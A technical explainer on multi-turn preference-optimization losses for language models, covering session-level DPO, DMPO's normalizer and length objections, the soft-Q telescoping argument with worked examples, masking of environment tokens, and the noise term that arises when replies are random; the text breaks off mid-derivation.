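# Multi-turn preference losses for language models: the occupancy-measure, length-normalized and soft-Q versions

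## What does a multi-turn preference loss optimize, and what is said to go wrong?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's judgements, then train the language model to score well on that reward model, sampling from the language model repeatedly. DPO instead uses a single classification loss and requires no sampling during training.

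DPO's derivation covers one prompt and one response. When language models hold long conversations, browse websites or run code, it is often more useful to compare whole runs of messages, with replies in between. Developers apply DPO to these runs by adding up the terms for all of the model's messages. Critics object that the derivation then fails, because a normalizing constant that used to cancel no longer does, and the two runs may differ in length. Researchers have proposed three repairs, which are sometimes combined. One penalizes changes in how often the model visits each situation instead of changes in what it writes there. Another divides by length. The third rederives the loss from soft Q-learning, a branch of reinforcement learning that assigns each situation a value for the rewards still to come.

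### Turns, states and trajectories

A turn is one message or action by the model, followed by a reply from a user, a tool or an environment. Take WebShop, a simulated shopping site on which several of the papers test their agents. The prompt $x$ describes a product to buy. The model's first action $a_1$ might be a search query, and the site's reply $o_1$ is a page of results; the model then clicks on an item, gets another page, and so on until it buys something. The whole run is a trajectory,

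$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T),$$

where $T$ counts the model's turns. The state $s_t$ is the full history before turn $t$, replies included: $s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. So $s_1$ is the prompt alone, and two trajectories that diverge at some turn never share a state again, because each later state still contains the point of divergence.

The language model is a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each possible turn given the history. The environment has its own probabilities, $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, which the model does not control. The full probability of a trajectory given its prompt is the product of the model's and the environment's probabilities, but most papers write only the model's. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives the plainest version of this convention, in which the environment's tokens enter the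 context but receive no probability.

Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually after some supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio of a turn is $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$; it is positive where training has made the turn more likely. Its average over the trained model's own choices at a state is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree there and positive otherwise. With these pieces Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, state the goal of multi-turn preference training as

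$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\, u(\tau) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big].$$

Here $u(\tau)$ is the utility of the trajectory, for instance 1 if a maths problem ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The temperature $\beta$ (written $\eta$ by Xiong and colleagues) controls how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain, for the single-turn case, that this penalty keeps the model near the text on which the reward is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

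Nobody observes $u$ directly in preference data. What the trainer has is a set of pairs $(\tau^w, \tau^l)$ that start from the same prompt, the first preferred to the second. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparison:

$$P(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\big(u(\tau^w) - u(\tau^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal the first trajectory's utility minus the second's. The first is preferred 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 50% if the utilities are equal. Adding the same amount to both utilities does not change these probabilities.

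### DPO for one prompt and one response

Set $T = 1$ and call the single response $y$. The goal becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

with $r$ for the reward. This problem has a known solution, the Gibbs form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

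The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted towards high reward, more strongly when $\beta$ is small. The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

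As it stands the formula is of little use, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The DPO derivation turns it round and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model for two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can compute, and replacing $\pi^*$ by the model in training gives the DPO loss. With $\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, it reads

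$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y^w) - \rho_\theta(y^l)\big]\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio of $+2$ on the preferred response and $-3$ on the rejected one gives a margin of 0.5. The model then assigns a 62% probability to the preference in the data, and the loss on that pair is 0.47. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly.

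Rafailov and colleagues prove that losing $Z(x)$ does no harm here. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so they cannot be distinguished from preference data and don't need to be. But $Z(x)$ cancels only because the two responses share a prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents the derivation in this single-turn form.

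### From one response to a whole session

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies the DPO loss to agents on multi-turn tasks. Its method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), first trains a base agent to imitate expert trajectories. The base agent then attempts every training task once. When its reward differs from the expert's, ETO pairs the two trajectories, marks the one with the higher reward as preferred, and trains the agent on these pairs with the DPO loss. The expert trajectories average 4.9 turns on WebShop, 10.1 on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 14.4 on ScienceWorld (simple science experiments).

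The loss looks the same as before with a trajectory in the place of the response. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, write it out turn by turn, which makes its structure easier to see:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right).$$

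This is session-level DPO: log-ratios summed at equal weight over all the model's turns. (Ma and colleagues use the label more broadly, for any DPO-type loss on whole sessions, including the reweighted loss DMPO, short for Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization.)

The sums include every token the model wrote. In ETO that includes the reasoning text before each action, since Song and colleagues treat reasoning and action as one unit. The sums leave out the instruction and the environment's replies, although the model's probabilities are conditioned on both. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) names this as the main difference between its multi-turn loss and standard DPO. Leaving out the replies does not change the trajectory's log-ratio, because the environment's probability for a given reply is the same whichever model is acting and so cancels. Xiong and colleagues write out this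 step in full. They also describe an older practice of treating the entire transcript, including tool output, as one response, which does change the loss by rewarding or penalizing the model for text it didn't write.

Song and colleagues justify their loss by treating the whole trajectory as one long response and applying the single-turn argument. Their partition function sums over all trajectories that could follow an instruction, so it depends only on the instruction and cancels as before. They also tried comparing single steps instead of whole trajectories. With the same training settings, the WebShop agent's average reward fell to 8.3 out of 100, compared with 67.4 for whole trajectories. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, slightly below the base agent's reward. They suspect that the final reward is a poor measure of any one step's quality.

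### The two objections

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, reject ETO's use of the loss and propose DMPO instead. They work turn by turn, with a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ for each action and a KL penalty at each state. The DPO derivation, they point out, has a partition function $Z(s)$ that depends on the current state, and this "precludes its cancellation under the policy constraint in the multi-turn setting". (By the policy constraint they mean the KL penalty on what the model does at each state.)

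They leave it at that one sentence, but the worry is easy to spell out. Solve for the reward at every turn, as in the single-turn case, and each turn contributes its own $\beta \log Z(s_t)$. Subtracting one trajectory from the other leaves

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log Z(s_t^w) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log Z(s_t^l).$$

The terms for $t=1$ match because both trajectories start from the prompt, but later terms can differ. Suppose the second turn offers two actions that the reference policy picks equally often, and let $\beta = 1$. If the preferred trajectory has reached a state where the actions earn rewards of 1 and 0, $\log Z$ there is about 0.62. If the other trajectory has reached a state where both actions earn 0, its $\log Z$ is 0. This leaves a gap of about 0.62 in the log-odds that session-level DPO has no term for.

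The objection about length arises at the next step, where Shi and colleagues replace the policy constraint with a constraint on the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends at each state-action pair. This makes $Z$ the same constant for all states, but it still doesn't cancel if one trajectory contains more copies of it than the other. With $T_w = 5$ and $T_l = 8$, one trajectory contains five copies of $\beta \log Z$ and the other contains eight. Shi and colleagues discount later turns by a factor $\gamma$, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the difference is 1.6 copies instead of three. They argue that this remainder is a length-dependent bias that hurts the trained model more as the difference in length grows.

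Both complaints are now widely accepted in the field. Ma and colleagues repeat them, add that ETO lacks a formal guarantee, and cut equal-length segments out of the two sessions so that the constants match in number. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), on agents that operate a computer terminal, argues that standard DPO is "mathematically suboptimal" for multi-turn data because it treats the sequence as a single decision, and trains with DMPO instead. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a related complaint about length, that the empty placeholder steps used to align trajectories still enter the loss. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still uses trajectory-level DPO, though it faults the method for coarse supervision. Theoretical results also differ. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive a loss of the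 same summed form for trajectories of unequal length, in which only the value of the shared starting state has to cancel.

### What a sound derivation must supply

For comparing these losses, a derivation is sound if it states an objective, a model of how preferences arise, and a loss whose minimizer with unlimited data is the optimum of that objective. Single-turn DPO has a sound derivation in this sense. Suppose the language model is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover every response the reference policy could produce. The loss is then lowest when the differences between the language model's scaled log-ratios equal the differences between the rewards. Those differences determine the policy up to a constant, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant, so the result is exactly $\pi^*$.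 Whether a loss is sound depends on its assumptions as well as its formula. For example, Xiong and colleagues present the session-level loss twice in one paper, first as a plug-in that "does not always lead to the optimal policy", and then as the result of a derivation that requires the history to fully determine each reply.

All the derivations assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. ETO's data violate this assumption because the trajectory with the higher reward wins every comparison. Rewards in ETO lie between 0 and 1, so if the model were applied directly to these rewards, the better trajectory would lose at least 27% of the time. The violation remains however a derivation handles $Z$.

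A loss without a sound derivation may still train well. ETO raised average reward over its imitation-trained base agent from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, although on ALFWorld a second and third round of training left the agent worse than it started. Ma and colleagues, who consider ETO unproven, found it slightly better than single-turn DPO on a benchmark of simulated social dialogues. ETO scored 5.45 on average, DPO 5.34 and the imitation-trained agent 5.16. These scores come from single test runs, and ETO and DPO were trained on different pairs, so the gap between them may be due as much to the data as to the loss.

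## Does the state-dependent normalizer really survive across turns?

The normalizer does not survive if the history fully determines each reply. Every normalizer after the first enters a trajectory's utility twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. The first belongs to the prompt, which both trajectories share, so it cancels when they are compared. Shi and colleagues count each normalizer only once in their objection. That would be right if the single-turn formula, applied in the middle of a conversation, gave only the reward of that turn. But it gives that reward plus the value of everything that can follow, which includes the next normalizer.

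### The derivation over tokens

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the result for a single response. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so transitions are deterministic. Each token can have its own reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Preferences between trajectories follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each trajectory's utility equal to the sum of its token rewards.

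The argument needs two quantities. The soft value $V(s)$ is the best achievable future reward from a state, net of the KL penalty. The soft Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the corresponding quantity once the model has also chosen its next action. The soft Bellman equations connect them:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q(s_t,a)/\beta},$$

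with $V = 0$ once the text has ended. The first equation splits the future into the reward for this action and the value of the state it leads to. The second combines the possible actions in a way that favours the good ones. As $\beta$ shrinks, $V(s)$ approaches the highest Q-value available, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the reference policy's average. The equations can be solved backwards from the end, where the Q-value of the last action is just its reward.

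At any one state, once the later choices are settled, choosing an action is the single-turn problem with $Q$ in the place of the reward. The solution is again the Gibbs form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

Comparing this with the single-turn solution shows that $V(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$. The soft value is the very normalizer that supposedly fails to cancel. (Rafailov and colleagues add $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to their Q-values, which changes neither $V$ nor the policy.)

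Write $\rho_t$ for the log-ratio that the optimal policy gives to the action at step $t$. Taking logarithms and replacing $Q$ by the first Bellman equation gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\rho_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

The objection stops at $\beta\rho_t + V(s_t)$, which is the Q-value. Subtracting the value of the next state turns it into the reward. Now sum over the whole trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t + V(s_1) - V(s_{T+1}) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t + V(s_1).$$

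Each intermediate value is subtracted at the step that leads into its state and added at the step that leaves it, so these values cancel in a telescoping sum. If two trajectories start at the same prompt, subtracting one's sum from the other's also cancels $V(s_1)$, leaving the margin in session-level DPO.

The number of steps doesn't affect this. Trajectories of five and eight steps each leave only one normalizer, the prompt's, so a length correction has no extra copies to remove. In the earlier example, the preferred trajectory reached a state worth 0.62 and the other reached a state worth 0. The optimal policy's first-turn log-ratios already include that difference because they depend on where each first turn leads, so no 0.62 term is missing.

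### From tokens to turns

Xiong and colleagues carry the argument over to turns, for maths agents that write Python code and read the interpreter's output. In their main case the utility depends only on the final answer. With two turns, the derivation starts from the state $s_2$ that the model has reached after its first turn and the interpreter's reply. Choosing the last turn is then a single-turn problem with reward $u$, and solving it gives the value $V(s_2)$. Choosing the first turn is another single-turn problem, with $V(s_2)$ as its reward. Longer trajectories repeat the step once for each turn. With deterministic replies, this gives

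$$\beta\rho_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \;\text{ for } t < T, \qquad \beta\rho_T = u(\tau) - V(s_T).$$

The log-ratio of a turn therefore measures how far the turn raises or lowers the soft value.

The only new element is the reply between the action and the next state. Before the reply arrives, only the expected value of the next state is available. Summing over turns therefore leaves a third term beside the log-ratios and $V(s_1)$, namely the difference between the values of the states reached and the values expected beforehand. This term is zero when the history determines the reply. That is usually true of code execution but generally not of a human user's replies, and Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss, M-DPO (multi-turn DPO), is biased when the condition fails. Their printed formula subtracts the preferred trajectory's sum from the rejected one's, which would train the model towards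 the worse trajectory, but their derivation gives the opposite order.

For simplicity they fix the number of turns, and note that a shorter trajectory can stay in a final state until the others finish. That state allows only one action, so both models give it probability 1, its log-ratio is zero, and the padding adds nothing to the sum.

The token and turn versions are the same loss. A model writes a turn token by token, so the turn's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-ratio is the sum of their log-ratios. Values at states partway through a turn cancel just as values between turns do. The expected sum of the token-level KL penalties within a turn also equals the KL penalty on the whole turn.

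### A worked example

Let $\beta = 1$ and suppose that a model can open a conversation with A or B. A ends the conversation, with utility 0. B always gets the same reply, after which the model chooses between C, with utility $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and D, with utility 0. The reference policy picks each option with probability 0.5 at both choices, so it produces A with probability 0.5 and BC and BD with probability 0.25 each.

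At the second turn, the normalizer is $Z = \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1.5$, so the state after B has value $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, and the optimal policy picks C there with probability $2/3$. At the first turn, A has value 0 and B has value $\ln 1.5$. The normalizer is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1.5 = 1.25$, so the policy picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The trajectory probabilities are therefore 0.4 for A, 0.4 for BC and 0.2 for BD.

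| Action | Optimal log-ratio | Same number as a difference of values |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.223 | $0 - \ln 1.25$ |
| B | 0.182 | $\ln 1.5 - \ln 1.25$ |
| C, after B | 0.288 | $\ln 2 - \ln 1.5$ |
| D, after B | −0.405 | $0 - \ln 1.5$ |

B and C sum to 0.470, which no longer includes the $\ln 1.5$ from the second turn. The margin of BC over A is $0.470 + 0.223 = 0.693$, which equals the difference in utility even though BC has two turns and A has one. BD and A both sum to −0.223, as they should, since their utilities are equal.

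Minimizing the session-level DPO loss also recovers the policy. With unlimited comparisons, BC beats A two-thirds of the time and BD beats A half the time. The loss is then lowest when BC's probability relative to the reference is twice A's and BD's is equal to A's. The probabilities of A, BC and BD are therefore in the proportion 0.5 to 0.5 to 0.25, and since they sum to one, they must be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

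The objection applies to a policy optimized only for the current turn's reward. Neither opening has any reward by itself, so such a policy would choose A and B equally often and still choose C two-thirds of the time. Its margin of BC over A would be 0.288, and the $\ln 1.5$ would indeed be missing. But that policy does not maximize the multi-turn objective, which is utility minus KL penalty. It scores 0.203, compared with 0.223 for the optimal policy and 0.173 for the reference.

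*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in reinforcement learning from rewards instead of preferences. It penalizes departures from the sampler, the policy that collected the data. One method adjusts each token's probability by the token's advantage under the sampler, which is how much more reward the token leads to than the sampler's average when the sampler writes the rest of the response. Because these advantages assume that the sampler makes the later choices, the normalizers generally do not cancel. Multiplying the adjusted token probabilities gives the Gibbs distribution over responses only if the product of the normalizers is the same for every response.

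In the example, with the reference as sampler, this method would give A 0.414, BC 0.391 and BD 0.195, close to the optimum but not equal to it. Zhang shows that using optimal soft values instead of the sampler's advantages restores the exact result. The telescoping identities in that paper also require the history to determine the tool outputs.

### With discounting

Some reinforcement learning methods count later rewards for less, multiplying each by a further factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step of delay. Rafailov and colleagues point out that two earlier lines of work connecting rewards to Q-values needed such a discount, whereas RLHF typically does without one. The cancellation works either way. With a discount, the first Bellman equation becomes $Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the reward of a turn is $\beta\rho_t + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Multiplying turn $t$ by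 $\gamma^{t-1}$ makes neighbouring values match again:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t + V(s_1).$$

The result is a DPO loss whose log-ratios have weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the example's optimum becomes 0.410 for A, 0.393 for BC and 0.197 for BD. The weighted margin of BC over A is 0.624, or $0.9 \ln 2$.

These weights are valid only if the KL penalties are discounted at the same rate as the rewards and preferences follow the discounted utilities. If an annotator judges only whether a conversation ended well, however long it took, there is no reason to discount. If the Bellman equation includes the discount, the sum must include it too. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes $\gamma$ in its Bellman equation but sums the differences between Q-values and values with equal weights,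 and describes the values as cancelling. With equal weights, they cancel fully only when $\gamma = 1$.

### The whole trajectory as one action

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, from September 2026, derives its trajectory-level loss by the same shorter route as Song and colleagues, treating the whole trajectory as one response. In the example, this means multiplying the reference probabilities of A, BC and BD by $e^u$, which is 1, 2 and 1 respectively. The products are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing by their sum of 1.25 gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 again.

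The two routes agree when replies are deterministic, for two reasons. First, the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of their KL divergences at the states along the way, so both routes impose the same penalty. Second, a policy that picks turns one at a time can produce any distribution over the possible trajectories, including the Gibbs distribution. When replies are random, the first reason still holds but the second fails, because the model cannot change the probability of a reply. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* includes tool outputs and a verifier's verdicts in its trajectories, so its derivation holds only where the history determines both.

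Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use both routes in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*. Their agents fix software bugs, and a trajectory whose code passes the unit tests is preferred to one whose code fails. They found that ordinary preference training leaves too little variety among the solutions, so they add an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. They derive their loss by the telescoping argument, explicitly assuming determinism. They then switch to the whole-trajectory view to study variety, on the grounds that code execution is deterministic.

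If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $\lambda$ is the weight of the entropy bonus, each turn contributes $(\beta+\lambda)\log\pi - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The values still cancel, but the optimum changes. Ordinary DPO preserves the reference policy's odds between two equally good trajectories. In the example, A and BD are both worth 0, so A remains twice as likely as BD. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda = \beta$, A would be only about 1.4 times as likely.

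### Why environment text stays out of the sum

The environment's probabilities cancel from the log-ratios. But a language model also assigns its own probabilities to the tokens of an interpreter's output, and training can change those probabilities. If the loss includes these tokens, it contains log-ratios that don't correspond to any choice by the model or any term in the objective.

The remedy is to mask them. Xiong and colleagues set the training labels of all user-turn tokens, including the interpreter's messages, to −100, a code for tokens the loss should skip, and remove their log-probabilities from the calculation. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) likewise sums log-probabilities over the agent's action tokens and not the state tokens.

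Xiong and colleagues compared masked training with a version that treats the transcript as a single response and also trains on the interpreter's output. They used four base models and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH (5,000 problems). Each model could take up to six turns per problem. In each round of training, the researchers sampled 30 trajectories per problem and paired one that reached the right answer with one that didn't. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with GSM8K before the slash and MATH after it.

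| Base model | Before preference training | DPO on the whole transcript | DPO with environment text masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking scores higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Each score has a standard error of about one point on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH because the number of test problems is limited, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but the agreement across models is fairly convincing. Masking also helped in all eight comparisons that used KTO, a related method that labels single trajectories as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs, though by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that faulty code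 produces long, odd error messages and that learning to predict them damages the model's reasoning.

Updating the reference policy made a bigger difference than masking for Gemma-1.1, the only model on which they tested this. They normally replaced the reference after each round with the latest trained model. When they kept the original reference, masked training reached only 79.9 and 48.0, below the unmasked version in the table.

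### Which rewards the preferences can identify

The log-ratios add up to the right utility, but the theory supports a weaker claim than that each one is the reward of its turn. Rafailov and colleagues first prove that reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one in the token setting. Given the Q-values, the Bellman equation yields the reward as $r = Q - V(s_{t+1})$. In the other direction, suppose that two different reward functions had the same Q-function, and work backwards from the ends of the texts to the first place where the rewards differ. All later values are equal, so the Q-values there must differ, which is a contradiction. The proof needs a process that never returns to an earlier state, as is true of a conversation when the state is the full history.

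This one-to-one match concerns Q-values, but preference data and the DPO loss involve only probabilities. A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and adding the same number to all the logits at a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the logits are read as Q-values, however, this addition changes the rewards they imply, so many reward functions share one policy.

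Rafailov and colleagues describe these families using potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that it leaves preferences unchanged when the compared trajectories start at the same state and run to the end. This is because the sum again telescopes, leaving only $\Phi$ at the start and at the end.

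In the example, one reward scheme assigns $\ln 2$ to C and 0 to everything else. Another assigns $\ln 1.5$ to B, $\ln\tfrac43$ to C and $-\ln 1.5$ to D. Both schemes give BC a total of $\ln 2$ and BD a total of 0, so no comparison of finished conversations can distinguish them.

In each family, the scaled log-ratio $\beta\rho_t$ is the member for which every soft value is zero. It equals the optimal advantage $Q - V$, the amount by which an action's Q-value exceeds the soft value of its state. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent the preferences from any token-level reward function, so choosing this member loses no generality. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on the interpretation of the log-ratio as an advantage.

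Treating raw logits as Q-values is riskier. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this to compute a soft value for each state from a DPO-trained model. But the DPO loss does not determine the constant added to all the logits at a state, so it does not determine the soft value either.

In practice, it matters that trajectories run to the end. If a trainer cuts BC to its first turn to match the length of A, the margin becomes $0.182 + 0.223 = 0.405$, which is the value of the state after B rather than the utility of the conversation. Ma and colleagues shorten sessions this way to equalize the number of normalizers. In the deterministic case, there was no surplus to remove, and cutting a session short introduces a value that the full sum would have cancelled.

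Comparing two actions at the same state is safe if the labels reflect how well each action can turn out under the optimal policy. The state's value cancels, so the difference between the actions' scaled log-ratios equals the difference between their Q-values. *Agentic-DPO* makes this kind of comparison, pairing an expert's action with a wrong one that the current model proposes at the same state.

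### Evidence that log-ratios assign credit

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* objects that trajectory-level DPO gives every action the same supervision, whatever the action contributed. This is true of the gradient from a single pair, which multiplies every turn in a trajectory by the same factor, but not of the optimum. In the example, the log-ratios at the optimum are 0.182 for B, 0.288 for C and −0.405 for D. The loss separates them because B occurs in both the best trajectory and a poor one. In real data, long histories almost never recur exactly, so the separation depends on how the network generalizes from one trajectory to another, and the derivation gives no guarantee about that.

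In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues looked for such credit assignment in a small model, Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In their main example, a user had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars in an interview and received an offer of 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that it mentioned an offer of 250,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The model's log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors. Two more examples in the appendix show the same pattern, with the wrong phrases "busted knee" and "iPhone". These three hand-picked examples show that credit assignment can happen, but not how often, and Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative. Each example is also a single response, not a conversation with several turns.

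Their second test relies on the telescoping sum. Consider a search that compares several continuations and keeps the one with the highest sum of reward, the KL penalty's reference term and the value of the state it reaches. Substituting the log-ratios for the rewards shows that this is the same as keeping the continuation with the highest probability under the optimal policy. Beam search selects by probability in this way, carrying forward a fixed number of the most probable partial texts.

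Searching with five beams instead of one raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15% on 256 held-out posts, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimization, in which a search exploits errors in a learned reward. The decline suggests that the trained model approximated the optimal policy only on text similar to its training data.

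A negative log-ratio does not prove that a token is bad. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's choices at a state equals minus the KL divergence from the reference to the trained model, so it is negative whenever the two differ there. At the first turn of the example, the average of −0.223 and 0.182 is −0.020. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, and we can then expect DPO to lower the probability of those responses on average. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in their summarization runs, even as the margin over the rejected responses grew. Comparing the log-ratios of different actions at the same state is more informative than looking at the sign of one.

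Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) soon used the log-ratios to select training tokens in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. They train a small model with DPO and score every token in a larger dataset by its log-ratio. They then train the final model on only 30% of the tokens, the highest-scoring ones in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring in rejected ones. They report better results than competing methods that use all the tokens. Their final loss also divides by length and drops the reference policy, so the gain can't be attributed to the token scores alone.

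In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) multiply each sentence's log-ratios by quality scores from GPT-4 and justify this as a local adjustment of $\beta$. The values still cancel if $\beta$ varies with the state, because the same derivation works with a different $\beta$ at each step. But each score depends on the sentence the model wrote, so the state alone does not determine it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, their method beat ordinary DPO by about one point on each of two models, 30.3 to 29.4 and 27.0 to 25.9, with confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

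## What happens when the user or environment replies at random?

When replies are random, session-level DPO no longer recovers the optimal policy, even with unlimited data. The telescoping argument holds only if each state's value after a reply equals the value expected before it. But a user can answer the same message helpfully or unhelpfully, and the conversation is worth more after a helpful answer. The preference label reflects this difference in value, which the model's log-ratios can't capture.

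### The transition-noise term

With random replies, the first Bellman equation contains an average over the states that the reply could lead to:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The optimal policy still has the Gibbs form at each state, so $\beta\rho_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ as before. When the utility depends only on the final result, this gives

$$\beta\rho_t = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] - V(s_t) \;\text{ for } t<T, \qquad \beta\rho_T = u(\tau) - V(s_T).$$

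Adding up the turns and solving for the utility leaves three parts:

$$u(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t + V(s_1) + N(\tau), \qquad N(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

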